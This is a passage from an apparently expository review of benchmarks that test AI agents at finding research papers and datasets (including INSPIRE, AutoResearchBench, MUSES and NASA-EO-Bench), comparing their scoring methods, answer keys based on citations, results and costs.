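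*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to set conditions that an agent can check only by reading whole papers. For each of 600 "deep" questions, annotators described one paper through minor details, such as a step in a proof, and disguised its subject. A tenth of these questions have no correct answer, to test whether an agent will report that it found nothing. Another 400 "wide" questions require the agent to find every paper that meets a set of conditions, about nine papers on average. For the wide questions, three language models read the text of candidate papers and voted on them, and experts audited the results.

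*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) takes its lists of relevant papers from 72 highly cited expert surveys of research on language models, which cite 3,815 papers in total. It gives agents only the topic of each survey. A paper counts as relevant if the experts who wrote the survey chose to include it. This is the loosest criterion of the five, since experts leave out good papers too.

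| Benchmark | Who writes the query | Who decides what is correct | Where the agent searches | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSaMaster-Bench | Experts | Experts with a checklist | Open web or the system's own index | Recall, precision and nDCG for the top 20 |
| PaperFindingBench | Mostly users of search tools | A program or a language model | Ai2's collection, up to June 2025 | Estimated recall combined with nDCG |
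| ScholarQuest | A language model | Language models, with expert checks | Mainly a fixed collection of arXiv papers | Recall |
| AutoResearchBench | Annotators and language models | Annotators, language models and experts | Over three million arXiv papers | Accuracy (deep), overlap with the key (wide) |
| TaxoBench | Nobody (the topic of a survey) | The survey's authors | Open web | Recall and precision |

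### How much agents find

Most agents miss most of the papers in the answer key. On PaSaMaster-Bench, PaSaMaster had the highest recall, at 33%. Six language models with web tools (DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) found between 21% and 29%. Google Scholar's keyword search found less than 2%, as expected for requests written as long sentences.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven commercial research agents on TaxoBench. OpenAI's o3 found the most, with 20.9% of the papers the experts cited, or about 11 per survey. Gemini found 15.2% and Grok 12.8%, while Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found less than 7%.

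On PaperFindingBench, Asta Paper Finder scored 39.7 out of 100. A simple general agent that alternates between reasoning and searching scored 26.4 with GPT-5, 20.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.3 with o3. Ai2's original announcement, *AstaBench* (2025), reported that Paper Finder scored more than double its closest rival. The gap narrowed after Ai2 rewrote the instructions to reflect the scoring rules more fairly, so part of the original gap came from instructions that didn't make clear to general agents what would earn points.

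In a separate biology test, Paper Finder succeeded 90.7% of the time, but it only had to include one target paper in a list of thirty. The fields differ, and finding one paper that answers a question is also much easier than finding all of them.

The lowest scores come from AutoResearchBench. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the deep questions with 9.4% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the wide ones with an overlap of 9.3%. AutoResearchBench excludes any deep question that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash could solve, or that a person could answer within ten minutes, so the deep-question score doesn't show how often an agent would fail on ordinary requests.

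Newer models did better on a carefully checked set of 100 ScholarQuest queries. GPT-5.6-Sol found 64.8% of the papers in the answer key, compared with 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and PaperScout-4B, a small model trained for paper search. On the full set of 1,111 queries, a search system called PaperScout had the highest recall, at 35.2%, but results on the two sets aren't directly comparable because their answer keys differ. None of these scores covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they are a better guide to which searches are hard than to what the best agents can now do.

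Exclusions are one thing that makes a query hard. GPT-5.6-Sol found 81.7% of the papers for setting-anchored queries but only 40.5% for scope-controlled ones. One query in the full set was for papers about remote replication but not local replication. All three specialised search systems that Pan and colleagues tested treated the excluded term as a search term and found none of the eight correct papers.

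### What the searches cost

Higher spending often brought little improvement. On PaSaMaster-Bench, GPT-5.2 cost $6.06 per query and had a recall of 25%, while GLM-5 cost $0.56 and reached 29%. PaSaMaster cost $0.05, because it uses an expensive model only to plan the search and small models to do the reading. On PaperFindingBench, Paper Finder cost about $0.06 per query and the general agent with GPT-5 cost $0.43. The same agent with Llama 4 Scout, a cheap model, cost $2.82 and scored only 5.4. Bragg and colleagues note that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

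These are all running costs. They exclude the work of building a specialised system, which for PaSaMaster included reorganising a collection of over 160 million papers.

Longer searches didn't reliably help either. On AutoResearchBench's deep questions, GPT-5.4 reached 7.4% accuracy in about 6 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 4.2% in almost 29. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on long searches often repeated queries or revisited similar papers without learning anything that distinguished the candidates.

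Which agent is more efficient can depend on the unit of measurement. On the 100 ScholarQuest queries, GPT-5.6-Sol made twice as many tool calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro and found about 1,095 candidate papers per query, compared with 419. Its recall per hundred candidates was 0.06, while Gemini's was 0.10. But GPT-5.6-Sol used slightly fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because its queries were short and each brought in more new papers. Stopping early also inflates recall per candidate, because the easiest papers to find usually come first. The comparison is clearer when one system has both higher recall and higher recall per candidate, as PaperScout did against two older systems, PaSa and SPAR. Its recall per candidate was roughly twice theirs.

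### Equal recall, different judgment

Recall depends only on which correct papers appear in a list, so two systems with the same recall can differ in nearly everything else that matters to a reader. In Du and colleagues' results, GLM-5 had almost exactly the same recall as Google Scholar Labs, an AI search service that follows a fixed sequence of steps.

| | Google Scholar Labs | GLM-5 with web tools |
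|---|---|---|
| Recall | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Precision | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| nDCG@20 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Papers with a source error | 0% | 21.6% |

A paper has a source error if no real record matches it, or if its title, author, date or link is wrong. GLM-5 put its correct papers nearer the top, which suits someone who opens only the first few. But about one in five of its entries had source errors, which would carry over into a bibliography copied straight from its list.

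The length of a list can hide an even larger difference. Say two agents each find six of the twelve papers in a key, but one returns 8 papers in total and the other returns 60. Both have a recall of 0.50. The first has decided what is relevant, while the second has left most of that work to the reader. Xiong and colleagues score the wide questions by intersection over union to catch this. The measure divides the number of correct papers returned by the number of different papers in the list and the key combined:

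IoU = |returned ∩ key| / |returned ∪ key|

The first agent gets 6/14, or 0.43, and the second gets 6/66, or 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues reran TaxoBench with three newer agents and a neutral description of each topic. The best recall rose from 20.9% to 25.1%, but mainly because the agents listed more papers, and their precision fell. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 19.7%, below the 24.4% that o3 had reached. Judged by recall alone, the newer agents would have seemed better at choosing papers.

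High recall can also come from software around the model. In the ScholarQuest tests of language models, the model chose the queries and the papers whose citations to follow, but a shared program scored the candidates for relevance and ranked them. GPT-5.6-Sol's 64.8% is therefore evidence that the model is good at finding relevant papers, but much weaker evidence of how well it could choose which of its thousand candidates to keep.

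### What stated conditions make possible

The best argument for these tests is that people can check the answers. If an agent returns a paper on federated learning from the wrong journal, anyone can see which condition it broke. If the request didn't state what counts as relevant, the agent could defend almost any choice by saying it understood the problem differently.

Xiong and colleagues used the stated conditions to check their own answer key, since low precision might have meant that agents were finding good papers the annotators had missed. Experts reviewed a sample of the papers that three leading models had returned but that were not in the key, and 96% of them failed at least one condition. TaxoBench can't be checked this way because no written rule determines whether a survey should have cited a paper.

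Clear conditions also let researchers sort errors by cause, which a single score would not show. In a hand-labelled sample from the wide questions, 85% of Claude Opus 4.5's errors came from keeping too many papers without applying every condition. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% of errors involved papers that fell just outside the right answer. Claude therefore needs to filter more strictly, and Gemini needs to interpret the limits of a request more precisely.

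With a fixed collection, researchers can change one part of a search at a time. Ai2 gives agents standard search tools so that a good score reflects an agent's reasoning and not privileged access to papers. This precaution seems justified. When Xiong and colleagues replaced their specialised search tool with open-web search and kept everything else the same, average accuracy on the deep questions across four models fell by about a quarter, from 5.4% to 4.0%.

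Researchers do sometimes make requests in this form. Someone preparing a systematic review, or checking whether anyone has already run an experiment, knows the conditions and wants every paper that meets them. These benchmarks come close to measuring how well an assistant does that work.

On an open brief, most of the important choices come before the query is written. The person who wrote the query about hospitals had already decided to read about federated learning. A researcher who knew only that hospitals can't share their scans would have had to think of federated learning first, and might have looked into synthetic images instead. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, the query sets the probability of one hypothesis about what is relevant to 1 from the start, and nothing the agent reads can change it.

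## Tests that start from an open problem and score against later citations

When a request doesn't state what counts as relevant, a tester can use later citations to decide which papers are correct. Researchers eventually publish solutions to many open problems, and their papers cite the earlier work they used. The tester describes a problem as it stood before its solution was published, then checks whether an agent picks the papers that the solution cites.

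Ding and colleagues built INSPIRE, which has 476 test problems, each taken from a 2025 or 2026 computer-science paper. An agent scores by finding the earlier papers that the source paper built on, as inferred from its citations.

### Turning a finished paper back into an open problem

Each test problem goes through five steps:

1. Ding and colleagues search a database of research papers for recent, well-cited work. They leave out surveys and any paper with fewer than two usable antecedents.
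2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrites the target's title and abstract as a brief of about 180 words. The brief gives the motivation, the weaknesses of earlier methods and the properties a solution should have. It leaves out the target's name, method and results.
3. A date filter hides everything posted later than three months before the target. If the target appeared on 1 June 2025, the agent can find only papers posted before 1 March.
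4. Three language models grade the target's references by how much it relied on them. The grades form the answer key, which the agent never sees.
5. The agent reads the brief, searches, and submits a ranked list of up to ten papers. Its score is nDCG@10.

A reference that supplied the core of the target's method scores 7, one that supplied a component scores 3, and background scores 1. Tools and datasets score about half as much, and passing mentions score nothing. Ding and colleagues told the graders to mark down famous papers, because any keyword search would find them. They also excluded references more than four years old and kept at most ten per target. A paper's score therefore depends on both how much the target needed it and how hard it is to find. Only 179 of the 3,574 references count as the core of a method, so most targets have none.

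For example, the target might be a paper that reduces sycophancy by editing a model's internal activity. The brief would state that models agree with users too readily, that retraining them damages other skills, and that a better method should avoid this damage, but it would not mention internal activity. An agent would find much of the answer key if it guessed the right mechanism, but little of it if it guessed better training data.

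A brief can still reveal the solution. To check for this, Ding and colleagues had a model guess the target from the brief alone and flagged cases where it confidently named a paper. In one development example, about reconstructing images from a special camera, the model could not name the paper but made a good guess that the solution used Mamba, a type of neural network. An agent reading the same brief could make the same guess.

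The date filter also can't remove what a model learned in training. If the training data included the target paper, the model may reproduce parts of its bibliography. Ding and colleagues did not control for this, so the scores of the newest models may be somewhat too high.

### Where agents lose the useful papers

An agent can miss an antecedent because its searches never returned the paper, because it saw the paper but left it out, or because it ranked the paper too low. INSPIRE records every search result, so Ding and colleagues can measure these three failures separately. They call the stages resource exposure, selection and ranking.

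Let E be all the papers that the agent's searches returned and S the papers it submitted. For any set of papers A, let φ(A) be the nDCG@10 of the best list that anyone could make from the antecedents in A. Averaging over all targets gives

G_exposed = average of φ(E)

G_selected = average of φ(S)

G_final = average nDCG@10 of the lists as submitted

The losses are the gaps between these numbers:

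exposure loss = 1 − G_exposed

selection loss = G_exposed − G_selected

ranking loss = G_selected − G_final

The invented reading list on sycophancy, which scored 0.70, shows how this works for a single target. It included three of the four papers in the key, with the most valuable one in third place. Putting those three in the best order would raise the score to 0.96, so the ranking loss is 0.26. The remaining loss of 0.04 comes from the missing background paper. This loss occurred at selection if the paper appeared in the agent's search results, and at exposure if it didn't.

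Claude Opus 5 did best on INSPIRE, with an exposed gain of 0.480, a selected gain of 0.386 and a final score of 0.284. Its losses were

exposure: 1 − 0.480 = 0.520

selection: 0.480 − 0.386 = 0.094

ranking: 0.386 − 0.284 = 0.102

Nearly three quarters of Opus 5's total loss came from antecedents that never appeared in its search results. When antecedents appeared, it kept about 80% of their value when choosing which papers to submit, and about 74% of what remained when ranking them. The ten-paper limit did not force it to leave out any antecedents, since no answer key has more than ten of them.

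| Model | Exposed gain | Selected gain | Final nDCG@10 | Targets with no antecedent in any search result | Targets with at least one antecedent submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 17.4% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 31.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 35.3% | 52.1% |
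| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 56.1% | 35.7% |

Poor search technique is only one possible cause of exposure loss. An agent with a narrow idea of what is relevant will also write narrow queries, the search tool may be limited, and nobody could have guessed some antecedents from the brief. Ding and colleagues say that only an intervention could separate these causes. For example, an experimenter might name the right mechanism in the brief and measure how much the exposed gain rises.

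The comparison between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol is more informative about judgment. Their searches found antecedents of almost equal total value, 0.323 for Sonnet and 0.326 for GPT-5.6-Sol, so a test of search results alone would have rated them about the same. Sonnet kept 83% of that value in its submissions, while GPT-5.6-Sol kept 71%. They ranked the papers they kept equally well, so Sonnet's higher final score came from its choice of papers. Sonnet also made fewer tool calls per target, 17.7 against 26.3.

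More searching did not guarantee a better list. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 34.7 calls per target, more than any other model, and came fourth. But later searches still helped. Halfway through, the models had found only 64% to 74% of the value they would eventually find.

Finding one antecedent was much easier than finding several. Opus 5 submitted at least one for 72.3% of targets, at least three for 32.1% and at least five for 6.7%. The figures for three and five count only targets with that many papers in the key, so small keys don't explain the drop. One good paper gives an agent a place to start, but a researcher often needs a method, a way to measure its effect and a warning about its side effects, and these rarely come from the same paper.

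A Claude model wrote the briefs and another helped grade the references, which might have favoured the Claude agents. But any such advantage is probably small, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also a grader and came fifth out of six.

Ding and colleagues also tried to train a model to search better, using 1,549 earlier targets from 2023 and 2024. They gave a teacher model, GPT-5.5, the titles and abstracts of antecedents as hints and had it write example searches. They replayed each search with the ordinary tools and kept only examples in which every submitted paper had appeared in the results. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the transcripts, with the hints removed.

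On the 476 test problems, the trained model scored 0.166, up from 0.082 before training. The 95% interval for the improvement was 0.055 to 0.115. Exposed gain rose from 0.153 to 0.251, and the share of targets with no antecedent in any search result fell from 56.1% to 29.4%. The model also got better at selecting from what it found, keeping 87% of the value, up from 78%.

The training clearly changed how the model searched, but it's less clear what the model learned. A 2024 paper and a 2025 paper may build on the same method, so the answer keys for the training and test problems can overlap. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning which recent papers computer scientists tend to cite. The result also comes from a single training run, and another might give a larger or smaller gain.

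### Starting from a researcher's history

A test can also start without a published brief. People often come across important papers before they have a question to search for, perhaps in a conversation or a talk. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested how much a system can predict from a researcher's publication record alone. The system receives the researcher's earlier papers and ranks 2.33 million candidates. The test scores the ranking against the works cited in the next paper on which the researcher is last author, a position usually held by the head of the group.

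A system could do well by repeating the researcher's past citations, so the main score counts only works that the researcher had not cited before. In the main comparison, systems that used the researcher's history put at least one such work in their top 100 for 30% to 37% of about 134,000 cases. Ranking papers by popularity did so for 5%. Pandey and colleagues also replaced the researcher's history with those of other researchers on similar topics. The systems' nDCG scores were more than six times as high with the researcher's own history.

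These systems are more likely to find at least one relevant paper than to find most of them. One system that compares papers by their citation patterns placed at least one newly cited work in its top 100 in 32% of cases, but found an average of only 9% of the newly cited works per case. Adding the title of the next paper raised the share of cases with a hit by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the answer key, and adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12. However, a real title and abstract usually reveal the solution, so a brief written at the start of a project would probably help less.

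In *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a system is given the team behind a future AI paper and the members' publication histories. It then ranks earlier papers by how likely they are to be among the new paper's most central references. The best nDCG was 0.15, even though the score gives credit for papers ranked as low as 1,000th. Two systems reached that score: a GPT-5 agent with search tools, and a ranking program that an AI agent had spent up to 12 hours designing and testing. Ranking papers by how often the team had cited them before scored 0.10.

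Another result from Ajith and colleagues suggests that two teams can read the same papers and do different work with them. They gave GPT-5 the central references of a real paper and had it predict the paper's title and abstract. A model judge rated the predictions 5.64 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 4.31 for a randomly chosen reference from the same list.

### Looking for a method that fits the problem

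*MIR* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), short for methodology inspiration retrieval, is closer to INSPIRE's design. The system receives a research problem and its motivation, without the method, and ranks papers whose methods could inspire a solution. The 139 test problems come from computational linguistics. A paper counts as correct if human annotators had labelled its citation as one where the citing paper used or extended the earlier work.

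In one example, the problem is to shrink a large language model without losing performance. Ordinary retrieval returns a paper on shortening sentences, because both are about "compression". A better choice is a paper on training a small model to copy the hidden layers of a large one, which supplies a mechanism for solving the problem.

Garikaparthi and colleagues trained a retrieval system to tell good matches from bad ones using triplets, each containing an anchor (such as a research problem), a good match and a bad match. The training adjusts the system's numerical representations until the good match lies closer to the anchor than the bad one. The most useful bad matches come from the same subject area, since the system can't reject them on topic alone. Training raised mean average precision, which rewards placing correct papers early, from 49.1 to 56.9 out of 100.

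Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HyBIRD*, used the same problems and answer key. They kept the trained system and added a second score to represent the step from an abstract need to a concrete mechanism. This score uses hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry that suits branching structures. Mean average precision rose from 58.1 in their rerun of the original system to 59.0. The share of correct papers in the top five also rose, but the share in the top three fell slightly. The new geometry did worse than the original system when used alone, so its contribution is modest. Yang and colleagues see its main use as explaining a ranking, by showing which of the project's needs the retrieved methods cover.

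| Test | What the system receives | What counts as correct | Where it looks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSPIRE | A problem without its solution | Graded references of one later paper | Papers posted before the cutoff | nDCG@10 of 0.284 |
| MUSES | One researcher's earlier papers | Works newly cited in the researcher's next paper | 2.33 million papers | A hit in the top 100 for 37% of cases |
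| PreScience | A team's names and histories | References most central to the team's next paper | Earlier papers in a collection of 502,000 | nDCG@1000 of 0.15 |
| MIR and HyBIRD | A problem and its motivation | References whose methods the authors used or extended | A small fixed collection, in a larger and a smaller version | Mean average precision of 59.0 in the larger version, and 69.0 in the smaller one after a language model re-ranked the top results |

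The scores in the last column aren't comparable. MIR's collection consists of papers cited within the dataset, so a system has far fewer wrong papers to pick from than in a search of the whole literature. Systems tested on MIR and HyBIRD also rank a prepared collection once, while an INSPIRE agent writes its own queries and can adjust its search after reading the results. Of the four designs, INSPIRE is the closest to how an AI research assistant works on an open-ended task.

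### Are citations a fair answer key?

All of these tests use citations to judge what was worth reading. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, May 2026) criticizes that assumption. The researchers collected 250 computer-science papers from June 2025 and had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the relevance of each source from 0 to 5 by comparing the source's title and abstract with the full text of the citing paper.

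The judge rated 51% of the authors' own citations as moderately relevant or better (a grade of at least 3). For lists of the same length from the two best automated rankers, the figures were 86% and 88%.

Citations to teammates are far too rare to explain the gap of 35 percentage points. Sahu and colleagues found that authors cited papers by members of their own team about 2.5 times as often as the best rankers chose such papers, but these made up only 5% of the authors' citations. The judge also graded them slightly higher on average than papers by strangers.

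The judge's instructions explain more of the gap. They define relevance as how closely a source matches the citing paper's subject, and they call for a 0 for any source from a different research area. PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build models, got a 1 when a paper on AI safety cited it. So did Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, when a paper on a method of retraining models cited it. A paper on asset pricing got a 0 when a study of AI agents that design language models cited it.

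The automated rankers also had an advantage because they chose papers by comparing them with the full text of the citing paper, much as the judge did. The results also depend heavily on which grades count as relevant. The judge gave 38% of the authors' citations a grade of 2, for sources that treat the paper's subject as secondary. If those counted, about 90% of the authors' citations would be relevant, compared with about 98% or more of the best rankers' choices.

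The study shows that a raw reference list is a poor answer key for a test of topical search, because an agent would lose marks for leaving out PyTorch. It doesn't show that half of all citations are bad, and Sahu and colleagues accept that citing tools and foundational work is often justified. They recommend reporting both kinds of score. They had not yet checked the judge's grades against human grades, and they covered only computer science.

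INSPIRE avoids part of this problem because its graders score references by their role in the target and give no credit for passing mentions. The graders still have to infer that role from the target's text, and authors don't always write down what influenced them.

Pandey and colleagues asked researchers which earlier works had most directly inspired the central hypothesis or approach of their recently published papers, and received replies about 2,295 papers. Where a complete reference list was available, 89 of the 839 works that researchers named (10.6%) did not appear in it. The true share may be higher, because the survey offered researchers a shortlist drawn from their own references, which made cited works easier to name.

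Even when authors cited an inspiration, the text rarely showed how important it was. A classifier searched for passages in which the authors described building on a work's ideas, framing or methods, and found one for only 7.6% of the named works whose citing text was available. Two people read the citing text for 40 of the named works where the classifier had found no such passage, and they found none either, so the classifier was not simply overlooking clear statements. More than half of these papers came from the life sciences, so the figures may not apply to computer science, but they are a reason to doubt any answer key based only on published text.

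Garikaparthi and colleagues met the same difficulty when they examined 39 relevant papers from problems on which their system had done badly. In 7 cases, the paper could have helped with the problem but did not fit the approach the authors had taken. In another 17, the label was wrong or missing. Only the remaining 15 were errors by their own pipeline.

### When no citation leads to the source

Sometimes a useful paper is missing from the key because nobody working on the problem has heard of it. Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found the best-known example in the 1980s. It concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such connections, sets out the reasoning:

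1. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. Other articles, which didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson's argument joined 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's, and no citation linked the two sets. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* uses Swanson's phrase "complementary but disjoint" for such literatures. Each contains half of an argument, and researchers working in one don't know about the other.

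*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon (1989)* describes a double-blind trial that tested the idea in 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil. Swanson reported that the doctors concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay the narrowing of the blood vessels.

An agent given an INSPIRE-style brief on Raynaud's in 1985 might follow Swanson's reasoning and submit the articles on fish oil. Those articles would score nothing if the target were an ordinary drug study from 1986, but they would be among the most valuable papers in the answer key if the target were Swanson's own 1986 article. The agent's score therefore depends on which paper the tester happened to pick, even though its judgment is equally good in both cases.

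A test can't solve this by rewarding every surprising source. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated search for concepts indirectly connected to Raynaud's. When the program ranked them by the number of intermediate concepts they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th. Swanson didn't use such a list to find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, so the low rank doesn't count against his reasoning. But it suggests that an agent could propose many other distant connections, and it took a clinical trial to learn that this one was worth following up.

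Distant sources are also hard to find. *TCA-SIR (2026)*, a study of how to retrieve scientific inspirations, notes that matching words and searching within one field often miss the papers that matter. An agent that relies on those methods will rarely be able to make Swanson's choice.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that their key may leave out uncited influences, older foundations and papers that would have led to a different solution. They would also like independent checks on whether the briefs give too much away, and tests in other disciplines, with other search tools and a wider range of graders. They answer the broader objection by saying that INSPIRE measures the recovery of antecedents from the one line of work that the target's authors followed. They make no claim about how useful a paper might have been to somebody else, or about which papers caused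 the discovery.

That is a reasonable defence when the purpose is to compare agents over hundreds of problems. If good alternative ideas differ from the research that followed more or less at random, they lower every agent's score without changing the ranking. The defence is weaker if some agents are more conventional than others. An agent that always chooses the most popular approach will often match what later authors did, especially since the targets are themselves well-cited papers, while an agent good at finding connections like Swanson's could repeatedly score lower.

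Ding and colleagues suggest that people examine good papers missing from the answer key to find out how often this happens. Xiong and colleagues did something similar for searches with stated conditions, where a reviewer could check each rejected paper against the request. With an open brief, the reviewer would instead have to judge whether a paper could have led to a solution nobody has tried.

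## Choosing datasets: matching a request and improving a result

A tester can judge training data by its effect on a model, which is much simpler than working out whether an unread paper would have led to a solution. This is useful because datasets are harder to judge in advance than papers. A paper has an abstract and a full text that explain its findings, while a dataset may have only a title, a few tags and a short description. From these, a researcher has to guess whether the dataset includes the right variables, covers the right period or languages, has few errors and comes with a licence that allows the intended use. *Dataset search* (Chapman, Simperl and colleagues, 2019) treats finding data as a separate research field with its own problems and methods.

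*From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a misleading match. The request was for training data that uses commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code, as instructions for a model. A search returned four datasets about commits, but sample rows from two of them contained invented prompts instead of real commit messages. Those two datasets fit the topic but would not help a researcher who wanted to know whether models can learn from the terse notes programmers really write.

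### What a description leaves out

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scientific Data Skills* that descriptions of scientific data often omit how the files are organised and what each one contains. They wrote fuller guides for AI agents and tested them on 104 requests, each with one correct dataset. With ordinary records, an agent ranked the correct dataset first for 71% of requests. Searching the text of the fuller guides gave 70%. The figure rose to 81% when the agent first chose two of six scientific disciplines and then searched the ordinary records within them. Narrowing the search therefore probably helped more than the extra description.

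Even a relevant dataset may be hard for a program to use. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore". One agent searched the open web and the other searched an index of 90 million dataset records. About 60% of each agent's results were highly relevant, but only 28% of the web agent's results were also machine-readable and properly documented, compared with 46% for the index agent. The web agent returned results for 56 queries and the index agent for 40.

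The data itself can also be faulty. In *DCA-Bench*, Huang, Yu and colleagues report that mislabelled and outdated data are widespread on open platforms and that simple automatic checks often miss them. Somebody has to open the files, which takes time. In *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that people who work with data screen datasets by whatever is easy to see, then look more closely when a remaining doubt could affect their task.

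### Tests scored by match

In *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a dataset search test, NASA-EO-Bench, from 10,636 highly cited publications that used NASA data. GPT-5.4 read each abstract and wrote two requests beginning "I want to". The correct answers are the datasets that the publication cited, an average of 2.24 per request out of a collection of 8,058.

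A second measure used a language model as a judge. It decided whether each returned dataset measured the physical variable that the request called for. The two measures favoured different systems:

| System | Recall of cited datasets in the top ten | Share of the top five that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Small neural network trained on citations | 0.36 | 0.18 |
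| The same network combined with keyword search | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Text-comparison model trained on citations, combined with keyword search | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The small network had more than three times the recall of keyword search, yet the judge accepted no more of its results. The network had probably learned which datasets geoscientists tend to cite rather than which ones suit a question. Like citation keys for papers, this answer key counts suitable alternatives as wrong, such as a good rainfall record that the publication didn't use. But the judge isn't known to be reliable either, since Yu, Sun and colleagues did not compare its decisions with those of experts.

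Using Claude Opus 4.7 to reorder the top ten results for 600 requests raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct dataset) from 0.30 to 0.35. On a smaller sample, giving the model web and paper search raised the score from 0.37 to 0.39. However, an agent with those tools might find the publication the request is based on and copy its list of datasets.

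Citations can also be a way of finding data. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts*, built a system that imitates a common habit of researchers, who look for papers like their own and check what data those papers used. It works in three steps:

1. The system finds a few hundred papers related to the research question and collects the sentences around their citations, including sentences in later papers that cite them.
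2. A language model picks out the datasets named in those sentences and notes how the researchers used them.
3. A program merges different names for the same dataset and keeps the supporting sentences as evidence.

On eight computer-science topics, the system found 75 of the 185 datasets that expert surveys listed. Google Dataset Search found five, and DataCite Commons, a registry of research data, found none. Tan and Duan state that average recall across the topics was 47%, but the individual results average 43%.

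They also asked ten people from other fields, ranging from advanced master's students to researchers with doctorates, to propose questions and rate the results without knowing which system had produced them. The ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| | Citation-based system | Google Dataset Search | DataCite Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.33 | 3.07 | 2.60 |
| Utility | 4.09 | 2.46 | 2.66 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.13 | 2.49 | 2.84 |

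These differences are large, but the sample is small. The utility score is also a prediction, because the raters judged how likely they were to use a dataset in their research. And the method can't find a new dataset until somebody has cited it.

### Scoring the same data in two ways

In *DatasetResearch*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured both how well data matched a request and what a model learned from it. They took 208 datasets and had OpenAI's o3 write a request for each. Search agents looked for a suitable public dataset, while o3 tried to meet the same requests by writing 500 training examples itself. A model then rated from 0 to 10 how closely the description of each result matched that of the original dataset.

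Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on each resulting dataset and tested it on the original dataset. They reported its score as a percentage of the same model's score after training on the original. Without this training, the model scored 10% on factual tasks and 12% on reasoning tasks.

| Source of the training data | Match, all tasks (0 to 10) | Score after training, factual tasks | Score after training, reasoning tasks |
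|---|---|---|---|
| Search with GPT-4o-mini | 5.52 | 12% | 17% |
| Search with GPT-4o | 5.71 | 42% | 28% |
| Written by o3, after seeing one original example | 8.69 | 39% | 73% |

The two search agents had nearly equal match scores, but on factual tasks, training on the data GPT-4o found gave a result more than three times as high as training on the other agent's data. GPT-4o's data also did slightly better on these tasks than o3's, which matched the requests far more closely. On reasoning tasks, the data that matched most closely also gave by far the best results. A match score can therefore be a better guide to training results on reasoning tasks than on factual ones.

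### AgenticDS and HuDS-Bench

Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared more systems and kept the two measures in separate experiments. Their own system, AgenticDS, searches for training data on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. The copy they used listed about 910,000 datasets. AgenticDS handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model called the Planner separates the firm requirements, such as a licence or language, from mere preferences. It also writes several searches.
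2. An ordinary program called the Engineer runs the searches and follows links between datasets, models, papers and collections. It rejects a dataset that clearly breaks a requirement, but keeps one whose description doesn't mention it.
3. A language model called the Critic reads extracts from each description, along with sample rows where available, and scores how well the dataset meets the whole request.
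4. If the results aren't good enough, the Critic identifies the problem and the Planner adds new searches, for up to three rounds.

One request was for a large set of medical consultations in Hungarian only. None of the top five results was relevant, and AgenticDS reported that it could not meet the request. Two general-purpose agents returned English or Spanish data without comment.

The first experiment used HuDS-Bench, a set of 200 requests. GLM-5.2, a language model, wrote each request to fit a real dataset. Of these requests, 130 describe the data itself, and the other 70 describe its link to something else, such as a model trained on it. For each request, the researchers pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 search systems, which gave 24,908 pairs of requests and datasets in total. Another language model graded each pair 0, 1 or 2 by checking the dataset against the request's conditions.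 A human researcher independently graded 2,490 of the pairs and gave the same grade as the model for 84% of them.

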